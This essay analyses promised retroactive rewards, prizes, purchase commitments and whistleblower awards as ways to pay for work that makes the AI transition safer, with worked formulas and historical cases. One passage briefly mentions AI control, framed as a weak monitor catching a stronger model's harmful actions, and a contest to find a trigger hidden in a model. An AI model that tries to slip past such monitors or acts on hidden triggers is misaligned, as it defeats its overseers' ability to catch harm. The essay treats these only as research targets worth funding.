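# Promising Retroactive Rewards to People Who Help the AI Transition Go Well

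## What is being proposed, and what would make it work?

A retroactive reward is money or honour that a person receives after a deed, according to how much good the deed turned out to do. Several writers on artificial intelligence propose such rewards for people who help the world through the AI transition, meaning the period in which AI comes to match and then exceed people at most work, and its immediate aftermath. Others expect the rewards to come even if nobody promises them. Both groups hope that people who know of the reward will act differently now. Prizes and whistleblower awards rest on the same idea and have a long record. A reward for helping the transition is harder to make work, because nobody can describe the deed precisely in advance and the reward may be decades away.

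Suppose a researcher at an AI company discovers, a few weeks before a release, that the company's main test for dangerous behaviour in its new model does not work. The managers want to release the model anyway. The researcher can say nothing, or can resign and explain why in public, which would probably make the release safer but would cost the researcher a salary and shares. *AI and integrity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives $500,000 or more as an example of the sum that keeps such employees quiet, and suggests that donors offer to reimburse half of what a whistleblower loses. Suppose also that a well-regarded foundation has promised to pay up to $10 million, once the AI transition is over, to anyone whose conduct made it markedly safer. How much should that promise influence the researcher's decision?

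### Why safety work is underpaid

The researcher needs an outside reward because the market offers none. Economists call something a public good if nobody can be excluded from its benefits and one person's use leaves no less for others. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to look after AI training data, describes the safety of AI systems as a public good because people benefit from a safe system whether or not they paid for it, and any number of them can benefit at once. A company can charge its customers for safety, at least if they can tell a safe product from an unsafe one, but it can't charge everyone else who benefits. Economists call these wider benefits positive externalities, and as *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out, a company doesn't earn as much from them as they are worth to society.

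Companies likewise don't bear all the harm their AI systems cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says firms have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. Its example is someone using AI to make sexual images of a person without consent, where the harm falls on the victim. Competition makes this worse. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes, each company benefits when its competitors improve their security and would rather they paid for it, so all of them spend too little even when they agree the spending is worthwhile.

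*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that exploratory safety research is probably in short supply, because its costs come early and its findings reach people who paid nothing for them. The usual remedy is a public research grant, which the researcher receives beforehand. The public-good argument therefore supports paying more for safety, but leaves open whether to pay before or after the work is done.

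The gap could be very large. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts from what people will pay to avoid a risk of death. By that measure, avoiding a 1 per cent risk is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP a year, if the spending works well enough. Jones's fuller model supports spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year in most of the cases he tries, even with no weight on future generations.

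### Paying before and paying after

Push funding, such as grants and salaries, pays for effort in advance, while pull funding, such as prizes, pays for results afterwards. In *AI safety prizes*, the forum writer OscarD (2026) favours pull funding where the funder knows what result they want but not how to achieve it or who is best placed to do so. Grant applicants often know more about their chances of success with the work than they can prove, and a prize spares the funder from having to guess. *Pulling on AI Safety with Money*, an essay on how a large foundation should spend its funds, gives the example of the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. A donor may not know which team could find a cheap way to make theft less likely, but still know that the result would be worth paying for.

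An inducement prize is one that a funder announces in advance for reaching a stated goal, such as Netflix's million dollars for a better way to predict film ratings. A recognition prize, like most Nobel prizes, honours past work, and nobody specifies beforehand what it takes to win. The reward for the researcher in the example would have to be a recognition prize, since no foundation could have listed "resigns over a faulty test" among its goals. This is a weakness. OscarD thinks prizes work best where judges can easily verify a solution, and doubts that they suit policy work, where it can be harder to tell whether an idea is good than to come up with it. Good conduct inside a company looks similarly hard to judge.

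Judges must also decide whether to reward an act's ex ante value, which is the value one could expect of it at the moment of choice, or its ex post value, which is the value it turned out to have. Suppose the faulty test had a one in twenty chance of letting through a model that would do $1 billion of damage, and the resignation would certainly prevent this. Resigning is then worth $50 million ex ante. Ex post, it is worth either $1 billion or nothing, and if the company withdraws the model, perhaps nobody will ever learn which. A payer who rewards the full ex post value offers an expected reward of $50 million, but this is the right incentive only for people who do not mind a nineteen in twenty chance of getting nothing.

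Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the act. If a colleague was going to raise the same alarm two days later, the researcher's counterfactual impact is that the warning came two days earlier, however brave the resignation. The payer also has to consider whether its money made a difference. As OscarD notes, a prize has not necessarily caused the work that wins it; some winners would have done the same work without the prize.

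### Three versions of the idea

Proposals to reward people who help with the AI transition take at least three forms, and an objection to one often doesn't apply to the others.

The most modest proposal is a funded prize, in which a funder who already has the money pays it out within months or a few years for work that looks good by then. The Corrigibility Research Fund does this on a small scale for research on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off. The fund set out to award at least $200,000 in 2026, about half of it in prizes for existing work, according to *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026). By the end of September its manager, Max Harms, had given out $75,000 in two rounds. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (2026), Harms hopes that such prizes will become regular, predictable and large enough for researchers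 to aim for.

A conditional pledge has to be paid only if the AI transition goes well. In the discussion thread *Retroactive funding for alignment*, a founder of an early market for charitable results suggests paying out if humanity has survived the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can), or has survived a year with it. The founder's team spent about two years trying to start something similar, but could find nobody willing to pay the rewards later after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had been a source of much charitable money in this field. A 2025 proposal for medical prizes is also conditional. The US government would pay the prizes out of any windfall in tax revenue from AI, and would owe nothing if no windfall came.

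The last version involves no promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which houses the corrigibility fund, expects that people who come through the transition safely will want to reward those who helped. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger has discussed dividing future resources partly according to the good people did beforehand. Harms expresses a similar hope for everyone who contributes. Anyone who counts on such a reward is relying on a prediction about the character of a future society, without a contract or a named debtor.

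### What a promise is worth today

One formula covers all three. The value today of a promised reward is

V = R × W × C × D × J ÷ (1 + r)^n

where R is the reward, W the chance that the transition goes well, C the chance that the payer can pay, D the chance that the payer does pay, J the chance that judges recognise the deed, r the yearly discount rate and n the number of years until payment. Each chance assumes that the ones before it have come out well; otherwise the same misfortune would count twice.

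Suppose the foundation promises $10 million, and W is 0.7, C is 0.6, and D and J are 0.5 each. None of these figures looks hopeless alone, but their product is 0.105, so the promise is worth $1.05 million before any allowance for delay. Discounting at 10 per cent a year over ten years divides that by about 2.6, leaving roughly $405,000. The researcher would certainly lose $500,000 now, so the foundation would have to promise about $12.4 million for the researcher to break even.

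The formula somewhat overstates the value of the promise, because it treats a small chance of a fortune as worth its average payout. Most people with a mortgage would value it less. OscarD makes the same point about innovators who are too poor or too cautious to work for years in the hope of a prize, and recommends combining push and pull funding. Money may also matter less to the winner if the transition has gone well and nearly everyone is rich.

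C and D are easy to confuse. FTX's collapse was a failure of C because the money was gone. *Pulling on AI Safety with Money* describes a failure of D in a contest run by XPRIZE, a foundation known for large public competitions. Several teams met the objective criteria they had received but then failed a subjective round of judging, and XPRIZE paid no grand prize. The table shows the same example with one or two things improved at a time.

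| Change to the example | Value today |
|---|---|
| No change | $405,000 |
| Transition goes well: 0.7 to 0.9 | $520,000 |
| Payer can pay: 0.6 to 0.9 | $607,000 |
| Payment after five years instead of ten | $652,000 |
| Payer does pay: 0.5 to 0.9 | $729,000 |
| Judges recognise the deed: 0.5 to 0.9 | $729,000 |
| Payer can pay and does pay: both to 0.9 | $1,093,000 |

Because the factors multiply, adding ten points to the lowest chance helps most. The costs of raising them differ far more than the gains. Raising W by twenty points is the aim of the entire field of AI safety, and no foundation can buy it. Raising J takes judges, records and much argument about who did what. D is the cheapest to raise, at least for a payer who already has the money and can place it in escrow, with a third party who must release it when stated conditions hold. The payer can't use the money in the meantime,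 though the third party can keep it invested, and the other costs are mostly legal. Escrow also raises C, because the payer's later bankruptcy need not affect money it has already handed over. OscarD advises something close to this, a reputable funding vehicle with very little risk of going bankrupt.

Escrow does not help a payer who does not have the money yet, and D may be the hardest factor for such a payer. Much of the money people imagine spending on these rewards would come from the transition itself, and *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* warns that contracts over future income are typically unenforceable under common law.

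If the same $10 million is instead a prize held in a sound fund that pays out after two years, however the transition has gone by then, W drops out of the calculation. With C and D at 0.9 and J still at 0.5, the prize is worth about $3.3 million today, eight times as much as the pledge.

### Only the part that depends on the deed

Even the corrected value can mislead, because the researcher's incentive to resign is the reward they can expect after resigning minus the reward they can expect after keeping quiet. Suppose a rich society after the transition gives every living person $4 million. The researcher would receive this money either way, so it is almost no reason to resign. It does give everyone a stake in a good transition, but the public-good problem remains, because if resigning raises the probability of a good transition by one in a million, the researcher's expected gain is only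 $4.

Mistakes by the judges have a similar effect. Suppose they reward half of the people who did the deed and also, through error or favouritism, a fifth of those who did not. The formula should then use the difference, 0.3, which makes the incentive from the $10 million promise worth about $243,000 today. The matching offer in *AI and integrity* would pay slightly more, $250,000 on a $500,000 loss, and would pay it soon and only to people who had spoken up.

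### How long is the wait?

The ten years in the example are a guess, and forecasts of the transition have varied widely. In the proposal for medical prizes, the expected windfall comes within five to ten years of 2025. In 2022 the Future Fund, FTX's philanthropic arm, put the chance of AGI at 20 per cent by 2043 and 60 per cent by 2100, and it offered $500,000 to anyone whose analysis moved those estimates past set thresholds. Discounted at 10 per cent a year, the $1.05 million promise is worth about $650,000 if it is due in five years, about $230,000 if it is due at the start of 2043, and about $1,000 if it is due at the start of 2100.

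Someone unsure of the date should average these values, not the dates. If payment is equally likely to come in five years or in twenty-five, the average wait is fifteen years, and a payment certain to come in fifteen years would be worth about $250,000. But the average of the two values is about $375,000, because nearly all of the promise's value comes from the case where payment comes soon. People who expect a fast transition therefore have much more reason to care about such promises than people who expect a slow one.

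Delay can also benefit the funder. OscarD suggests that if investment returns are very high, paying a prize later could be more than twice as good as paying a grant today. This requires the funder's investments to grow faster than the rate at which the researcher discounts future money. If the funder earns 20 per cent a year, a dollar becomes $6.19 in ten years, which is worth $2.39 today to a researcher who discounts at 10 per cent. The advantage disappears if the researcher could also earn 20 per cent or cannot wait for the money.

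Early payment also has a drawback, since judges who decide in the second year do not yet know how the transition went. The Corrigibility Research Fund partly addresses this by allowing good work to win more than once, possibly in later years too. Researchers then get some money early, and some is left to award when judges know more, provided that the fund still exists and can pay, which its announcement does not guarantee.

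## Do prizes and purchase commitments bring forth the work they pay for?

Even a large prize from a reliable sponsor can fail to bring about new work, because the winner might have done the same work anyway. Governments, learned societies and charities have offered rewards for inventions for about three centuries, and in a few cases economists have tried to estimate how much of the work the rewards brought about. The most useful cases concern farm machinery, navigation and vaccines, where judges could test what people had made. Some AI safety work allows similar tests, but much of it doesn't.

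### Grants, patents and prizes

A funder who wants something invented can pay a team in advance, offer a prize, or leave the inventor to profit from a patent, which gives the inventor the sole right to sell the invention for some years. A patent costs the funder nothing, and it needs no judges because buyers decide what the invention is worth. Patents work badly when the people who need the invention are poor, or when much of the benefit goes to people who don't buy it. Vaccines for low-income countries have both problems. In *Advance Market Commitments* (2020), Kremer, Levin and Snyder add that governments press a company to cut its price once it has developed the vaccine.

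A prize is better than a grant only when the winner is hard to predict and success is easy to check. If the likely winner is obvious, OscarD would fund that person in advance. A well-publicized prize can attract more effort than the money alone would justify, though publicity is a drawback if the work is sensitive. Entrants must also be able to absorb the loss if they fail, as most will.

Several teams may also end up doing the same work. Suppose a funder offers $10 million for a cheap device that reveals tampering with AI chips. Each team that enters must spend $1 million and has a one in five chance of success, independent of the others. If several succeed, they are equally likely to win. With n teams, each can expect to win

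$10 million × (1 − 0.8^n) ÷ n

which is about $1.04 million for eight teams and $960,000 for nine. If the teams don't mind risk, eight will enter, and there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one of them succeeds. The eighth team adds only about four percentage points to that chance. If the device is worth $10 million to the world, those four points are worth about $420,000 and cost $1 million, and four teams would have been the best number. But if the device is worth $100 million, fourteen teams would be worth having, and the prize attracts too few. For a problem as valuable as preventing an AI catastrophe, too few entrants looks like the bigger worry.

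In practice, entrants sometimes spend more than this calculation implies. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) mentions a $10 million prize for suborbital spaceflight on which 26 teams together spent more than $100 million. That is nearly $4 million each, for average winnings of about $385,000. Perhaps the teams were overconfident, but they may also have wanted the fame or hoped to sell the technology.

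Teams competing for a prize have reason to keep their early results, tools and failures to themselves, so they may explore the same dead ends. OscarD suggests interim prizes for partial results, and even for promising failures, on condition that the winners share what they learned. Interim prizes also help entrants who can't finance years of work. Investors can help them too, by funding the work in return for a share of the winnings. OscarD would combine rewards for results with direct research funding, and Kremer and colleagues likewise intend purchase commitments to supplement such funding.

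### Medals for farm machinery

The Royal Agricultural Society of England held a show almost every year from 1839 to 1939 and gave prizes for new machines at each one. It announced a year ahead which kinds of machine it would reward. Its engineers then tested the entries, for instance by trying reaping machines on a working farm at harvest. If no entry was good enough, the Society gave no prize. In 1877 it withheld a gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine, then awarded it a year later to an improved version of one of the losing machines. Over the century inventors entered 15,032 machines and won 1,986 awards.

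Brunt and colleagues compared the prizes on offer with the number of British patents in the same categories of machinery. This comparison could mislead if the Society offered prizes for the machines that were already improving fastest. From 1856 to 1872, however, it rotated the prizes among three groups of machinery on a three-year cycle fixed in 1855. Inventors' progress is unlikely to have followed the same cycle by chance, so if patents for a group rose when its turn came, the prizes were probably the reason.

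| Change in what the Society offered | Competition entries, 1839–1939 | Patents, 1856–1872 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the prize money | +7% | less than +1% |
| One more medal of any kind | +12% | +8% |
| One more gold medal | +53% | +12% to +16% |

Medals seem to have done more than money. The cash was small, about a third of the price of a single winning machine, whereas a maker could advertise a medal to every later customer. Some of these estimates are fragile. When Brunt and colleagues looked at the whole century, they could not distinguish the effect on patents from zero. The Society also announced only 16 gold medals in that time, so the most striking figures rest on few cases. The effect of gold medals on entries is no longer statistically significant in one version of the analysis that accounts for prize money.

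The new patents might also have come at the expense of other inventions. Brunt and colleagues followed inventors who appear in the records more than once, and found no clear sign that they switched to whichever machines had prizes that year. Patents also rose among inventors who never entered the competitions, perhaps because they learned from the prizes which machines farmers needed. In 2011 Brunt and colleagues concluded that redirected effort could not explain the increase, but in the published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (2012), they accepted that it explained part of the increase.

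Patents are an imperfect measure of new work here. Some inventors may have held a machine back until prizes were offered for its type, and others may have patented designs only because showing them in public exposed them to copying. Either would make the prizes look more effective than they were. But inventors patented only about a sixth of the machines they entered, so counting patents misses most of them.

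The judges could also reward machines that nobody had asked for. The Society announced 205 silver medals and awarded 498, and the extra ones were recognition prizes of the kind that the researcher with the faulty test would need. Brunt and colleagues estimate only the effect of the announced prizes, so we can't tell from their results whether inventors also worked in the hope of an unannounced medal.

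The trials used for judging probably cost several times as much as the prizes. In 1878 they cost about £2,000 a year, when the Society was offering five to ten awards annually and the average cash prize was worth around £50.

An older society had much less success. The economist Zorina Khan studied the Royal Society of Arts, which began offering prizes in the eighteenth century, and Marginal Revolution's *18th century prizes really stimulate innovation* (2017) reproduces her abstract. Khan found that people with commercially valuable inventions usually took out patents and ignored the prizes, which left the Society with the less valuable inventions. It eventually called its efforts "futile" and campaigned for better patent laws. Its earlier hostility to patents may explain much of the difference, since the agricultural society let inventors have both a patent and a prize. AI safety has a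 similar problem, because the most capable researchers can earn large salaries at AI companies. A prize that is too small, or that they can't combine with a salary, may attract mainly people with worse alternatives.

### The longitude reward

In 1714 the British Parliament promised a reward for a practical way to find a ship's longitude, its position east or west. According to the blog Map Happenings (2022), a method accurate to one degree would earn £10,000, one accurate to two-thirds of a degree £15,000, and one accurate to half a degree the full £20,000. One way to find longitude is to carry a clock that keeps the time of the home port and compare it with local time by the sun. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so a clock error of two minutes puts the longitude off by half a degree. To stay within that limit on a six-week voyage, the clock could gain or lose only about three seconds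 a day.

John Harrison, a carpenter who had taught himself clockmaking, came to London in the 1730s seeking the reward and money to continue his work. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?* describes how the reward's judges, the Board of Longitude, agreed in 1737 to pay him £500, half up front, to build a better clock. More grants followed, and by 1760 he had received £4,000, forty times the Astronomer Royal's annual salary, and had spent 19 years on his third clock.

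Harrison's fourth timekeeper, a large watch, sailed to Jamaica in 1761, but the Board judged the trial insufficient. After a second trial, to Barbados in 1764, everyone agreed that the watch had kept time within the strictest limit. But the Board recommended paying £10,000 only after Harrison had explained how it worked. The other £10,000, less what he had already received, would wait until other makers had produced similar watches. Parliament wrote these terms into a new act in 1765. Harrison and his son thought the Board had changed the rules after he had won, and he did not get his final payment until 1773, when Parliament bypassed the Board and granted it.

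*The historian and the longitude* (Oxford University Press, 2017) defends the judges. The original act required a test on a single voyage, but it also required a method that was "practicable and useful at sea", and one excellent watch might have been a fluke or the work of a man whom nobody could imitate. That worry proved justified, since Harrison's watch never went into regular production and the marine clocks that sailors eventually used followed a different design by John Arnold and Thomas Earnshaw. Still, the Board could have asked for a second maker's copy before the voyage, when the demand would have been less of a blow to Harrison. Because it asked only afterwards, later inventors had reason to check the conditions of a British government prize carefully before spending decades on it.

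Burton and Nicholas (2017), in *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude*, conclude that the longitude reward drew in important inventors, that interim payments helped to finance research, and that patents encouraged inventors to disclose their methods. An earlier version of the study (Nicholas, 2015) found that the timing of the interim payments had no systematic effect on who entered or what they patented. The reward and the payments together plausibly kept Harrison, a talented outsider, at work. It is harder to say how many years sooner they gave sailors a usable clock, because there was only one such reward and French clockmakers were making advances independently of him. *Why innovation prizes fail* (Works in Progress, 2022) argues that prizes are best at promoting refinements. That fits the agricultural medals well, since many of them went to better versions of machines that farmers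 already had.

### A promise to buy vaccines

An advance market commitment is a binding pledge to buy or subsidise a set quantity of a product that does not yet exist. Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed such commitments in 2004 for vaccines against diseases such as malaria. The pledge addresses what economists call the hold-up problem. Once a company has paid for research and a factory, it can recover that money only by selling the vaccine, so a large buyer can bargain the price down to little more than the cost of making each dose. The company foresees this and never builds the factory. A binding price, agreed before the company invests, removes that risk. The researcher who resigns over a faulty test is in a similar position, because by the time payment is due the payer already has what it wanted.

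*Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) uses a formal model to show that the right terms depend on how close the product is to completion. The main task is to pay for research when nobody has yet invented the vaccine, and to persuade companies to build enough factories when it is in late trials. A simple subsidy on each dose is a poor way to get those factories built, because a sole supplier with a small factory will still collect the whole fund, only more slowly. Kremer and colleagues recommend tying the money to the capacity each company promises.

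In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to test the idea on vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia. Gavi, an international alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, ran the programme from 2009. Companies competed for ten-year contracts with a maximum price of $3.50 a dose. Gavi expected to need 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised 30 million a year was allotted 15 per cent of the fund, or $225 million. Gavi paid this as an extra $3.50 on each early dose until the company's share ran out, after about 64 million doses, or 21 per cent of the contract. Including this extra, a company paid the original maximum price throughout would receive $1.275 billion for 300 million doses, an average of $4.25 each.

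Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines Annual Report* for 2019 lists yearly purchases totalling about 1.02 billion doses since 2010, and by then 60 of the 73 eligible countries had introduced the vaccine. Precision Vaccinations (2021) reports another 139 million doses for 2020, the programme's last year. Kremer and colleagues estimate the number of lives saved at about 700,000.

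The commitment itself may have saved far fewer of those lives. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières points out in its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000 and that other manufacturers had begun developing theirs before the programme started. Gavi's own final evaluation found no evidence that the commitment sped up research on new vaccines, though it credits the commitment with encouraging multi-dose vials, which made supply cheaper. The programme therefore hardly tested whether a promise to buy can lead to an invention, though it was a better test of whether such a promise can get companies to build factories.

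Kremer and colleagues compare the pneumococcal vaccine programme with rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an advance commitment. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world rate almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. They estimate that if the pneumococcal vaccine had spread as slowly as rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer children would have received it and more than 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost. If the commitment caused the whole difference, its $1.5 billion paid for those years at a cost of at most about $125 each, on top of the ordinary price of the vaccine. If it caused a tenth of the difference, the figure is about $1,250.

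The three economists, who helped to design the programme, admit that they "lack a valid counterfactual", and a single comparison vaccine can't establish whether the commitment raised coverage. *Unjournal Evals*, a set of public reviews of their paper, recommends further checks on the estimates. Gavi's evaluators compared three other vaccines and also thought that the commitment had probably raised coverage, but they allowed that demand might have been high without it because the disease was so common. It seems most likely that the commitment brought doses forward by some years and that most of them would eventually have arrived without it.

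MSF's other complaint is that donors overpaid. Pfizer and GSK, the only two suppliers until the end of 2019, received 82 per cent of the fund. They were slow to expand, and from 2012 to 2014 supply fell short by up to 29 million doses. When the Serum Institute of India joined in 2020, it charged $2 a dose, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Pneumonia vaccine price drops dramatically for lower income countries* (2020). Kremer and colleagues accept that at least one of the first two companies would probably have taken less than $3.50. But they calculate that offering $3.50 was still better than offering $2 if the lower price carried even a 4 per cent risk that the companies would refuse, because a refusal would have left so many children without the vaccine. A funder of AI safety could make the same argument for paying generously if the work is as valuable as a vaccine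 and nobody would do it for less.

### Which AI safety problems could a prize describe?

In a July 2026 post, OscarD goes through AI safety field by field to find where a funder could specify what it wants. OscarD considers the most promising field to be verifying how people use computing power. One proposal is to fit data centres with devices that allow them to run AI models but not to train new ones, so that countries could check each other's compliance with a limit on training. A funder could offer a prize for a working prototype that met set standards of cost and quality, or promise to buy a certain number of devices.

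The vaccine programme suggests that such a promise might subsidise a product that meets the specification but that nobody wants. To prevent this, Kremer and colleagues want the eventual users of products not yet invented to pay part of the price. Few data centre owners will want to pay for a device that limits their own chips. The natural customers are governments that have signed an agreement on training, but for now a seller would have to guess whether any will. A donor's commitment could pay for the invention in the meantime, but it could not show that anyone would install the device.

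OscarD puts AI control, which means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it is trying to, somewhere in the middle. A funder could set a test in which a weak supervising model must catch a minimum share of a stronger model's harmful actions within a fixed computing budget. Solutions to some problems in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, are also easy to check. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran a $50,000 contest to find a trigger they had hidden in a model. But the field changes quickly, and a prize for today's favourite method may reward something researchers abandon within a year.

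OscarD doubts that anyone can specify a solution to alignment, the problem of making AI systems want what their designers intend. A funder could promise billions of dollars once a varied panel of researchers agreed with great confidence that someone had solved it. But most progress will probably come in small steps, and a researcher choosing next year's project would have little idea what share of the prize a small step might earn. OscarD therefore prefers smaller, regular awards, such as best-paper prizes at conferences, but admits that judging them would take up experts' time.

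A reader of OscarD's original post proposes awarding prizes without specifying the work in advance at all. A jury would award $10 million to whoever had done most to make things go well in a given year. Ten different juries would judge each year, one per year over the following decade. Covering the ten years from 2027 would take 100 prizes, totaling $1 billion. This is close to the foundation's promise to the researcher, except that part of the money is paid early, as with the Corrigibility Research Fund's repeatable prizes.

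### Finding people to enter

In August 2026 Austin Chen, a co-founder of the charitable funding platform Manifund, replied to OscarD that people who like prizes underestimate how hard it is to find good entrants. Organisers have to approach likely candidates, make entering easy and give quick feedback, which Chen thinks matters more than a big pot of money. He cites an inexpensive book review contest on the blog Astral Codex Ten that has found excellent writers, and says he was unimpressed by the results of some very well-paid essay prizes from the foundation Open Philanthropy. These are only two examples, judged by one person, but the agricultural records are consistent with his view. With the average prize held constant, doubling the number of cash prizes raised entries by 23 per cent, while larger prizes brought slightly fewer entries.

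Chen also likes the idea of a "Nobel prize for AI safety", awarded each year by a trusted panel, with prestige as the main reward. Another commenter, Chris Leong, replied that money can help a new prize gain prestige. The Society's medals had an established reputation and helped to sell machines. A medal for safety research would have to lead to something researchers want, such as a job, a grant or influence over what AI companies do.

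Contests in AI safety have drawn entries before. The AI Alignment Prize ran for several rounds between 2017 and 2019. The organisers of a later contest, AI Alignment Awards, offered up to $100,000 for work on two problems, one of them corrigibility, but warned that most prizes would be between $1,000 and $20,000. In 2023 they reported 118 submissions and seven main prizes of $5,000 to $16,000. Nobody can say how much of this research the prizes prompted without knowing what the entrants would otherwise have written. More recently, Manifund's *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* announced twelve winners of a contest that had planned for three. One of its categories asked how to manage the large sums that AI wealth may soon bring to charity.

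### Retroactive prizes for corrigibility research

The Corrigibility Research Fund is a small, ongoing test of paying for work after it is done. Researchers don't have to apply for its prizes. Harms, an unpaid volunteer, watches the main forums and research sites for good work from 2026 and accepts suggestions by email. To avoid conflicts of interest, he won't give money to himself, his family or anyone at his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Critics of corrigibility can win, and Harms has already set aside prize money for one of them.

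*Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* gives four reasons for relying heavily on prizes. Prizes let Harms see the quality of finished work, they spare researchers from writing applications, and public awards draw attention to the best ideas. Harms also expects prizes to sometimes buy more research per dollar than grants, because many people will think about the subject in the hope of winning. The first three reasons are convincing for a fund with one volunteer manager. The fourth depends on how people respond to the prizes, which it is too early to know.

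Meanwhile, the Corrigibility Research Fund's first grant round showed that many people want money in advance. The fund received more than 100 applications for about $2.5 million in total. Harms made eight grants of $1,500 to $35,000, totaling $132,000, and thought many of the other applicants deserved funding too. Someone who needs a salary to start work can't rely on the chance of a prize next December. Harms hopes that a grant will get such work started and that a prize will reward it properly once it has proved good. Two of the grantees first contacted him after hearing him on a podcast, which supports Chen's point about finding entrants.

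The first prizes can't have caused all the work they rewarded, because the fund accepts research from the whole of 2026 and Harms announced it partway through the year. Paying for existing work may still be sensible if it persuades other researchers that the prizes will continue. Persuading them could take several rounds. They have good reason to wait and see, since the Future Fund promised prizes of up to $1.5 million that it almost certainly never paid after FTX went bankrupt.

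Harms plans to award at least another $60,000 in mid-December. He could ask the winners when they began their work and what they would otherwise have done, though people who have just received a prize may overstate its influence. A larger fund could learn more by rotating its prizes among research topics, as the agricultural society did. It would set the schedule several years ahead and check whether good papers on a topic became more common in the year its prize was offered.

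## Does payment for good conduct change conduct, or spoil the motive?

Helping the AI transition may also mean speaking up about a danger, refusing an order, sharing a safety technique with a competitor or delaying a release. People often do such things because they think it's right, and an offer of money might weaken that motive. Whistleblower awards, which the United States has offered in some form since the Civil War, are the closest existing example of a legal promise to pay later for useful conduct.

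### How the awards work

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, pays people who report breaches of securities law. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a whistleblower must voluntarily provide original information that leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. The SEC must then pay the whistleblower between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects, or between $2 million and $6 million on a $20 million penalty paid in full.

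Within that range, the SEC pays more if the information was important, if the whistleblower helped investigators, or if they first told their own company. It pays less to people who took part in the wrongdoing or waited too long to report it, and in 2025 it cut eight awards for delay. If the full 30 per cent is $5 million or less, the SEC normally pays all of it. The money comes from a fund financed by offenders' penalties, which held about $319 million at the end of the fiscal year. Whistleblowers still bear some risk. One saved investigators a great deal of time on a complicated case but received nothing when the SEC approved the award, because it had not yet collected any of the penalty.

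The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it. The Justice Department investigates in secret before deciding whether to take over the case. Offenders owe three times the damage plus a penalty. According to the Justice Department, a successful whistleblower typically receives 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers.

Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 of these suits in the 2025 fiscal year, and the department reported more than $5.3 billion in settlements and judgments from new and earlier suits. The law firm Paul Hastings puts the whistleblowers' share at only about $330 million, or 6 per cent. Slow payment probably explains part of the gap. TAF, a group that supports such suits, notes in its *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* that the year's total includes large judgments still under appeal, among them a $1.6 billion verdict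 against a drug company. Another law firm, Morgan Lewis (2026), warns that the suits also face renewed constitutional scrutiny, so even a promise written into an old law is not entirely safe.

SEC awards have varied far more. They fell from $600 million in 2023 to $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025, by Whistleblower Network News's count. A single award of nearly $279 million made up almost half of the 2023 total, so the fall doesn't show that the SEC became ten times stricter. The SEC rejected all 24 claims in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. By August it had awarded more than $88 million to 25 people. In 2025 it made awards to 48 people and refused 275, so about one claimant in seven succeeded. Most people who send a tip never make a claim.

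In October 2026 the US government announced new rewards for reporting fraud against it. *New $25 million whistleblower program promises big payouts sooner, DOJ says* (Viviani, 2026) describes an attempt to shorten the wait by paying a sizeable part of each reward much earlier. The terms are less clear than the SEC's, which guarantee a qualifying whistleblower at least 10 per cent of what the SEC collects. *Trump says U.S. will compensate fraud whistleblowers* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the president promised 1 per cent of any fraud reported, without limit, while the official website offered up to $30,000, and only if criminal charges followed. The president also said that he would personally decide who deserved payment. Someone who knows of a $100 million fraud could therefore expect $1 million, $30,000 or nothing.

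### Do larger awards bring better tips?

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) studies more than 5,000 False Claims Act suits filed between 1994 and 2012. Three federal appeals courts made decisions at different times that raised what whistleblowers could expect to earn, but only in the courts below them. The paper compares those lower courts with the rest of the country before and after each decision.

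The number of suits rose by 6.9 per cent. The Justice Department's average investigation became 36.5 per cent longer, the share of suits it joined rose by 3.2 per cent, and the share that ended in a settlement rose by 3 per cent. These changes suggest that the extra suits were not mostly hopeless, since the department should have dismissed hopeless ones quickly. Whistleblowers were also no less likely to complain inside the company first.

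These results are good evidence that higher rewards bring more reports, but weaker evidence that they bring better ones. Some of the court decisions gave whistleblowers more power to negotiate settlements, and others raised the damages or penalties at stake. Either change could produce more settlements or longer investigations even if the tips were no better. But Dey and colleagues found no sign of a surge in worthless suits, which would have been hard to miss.

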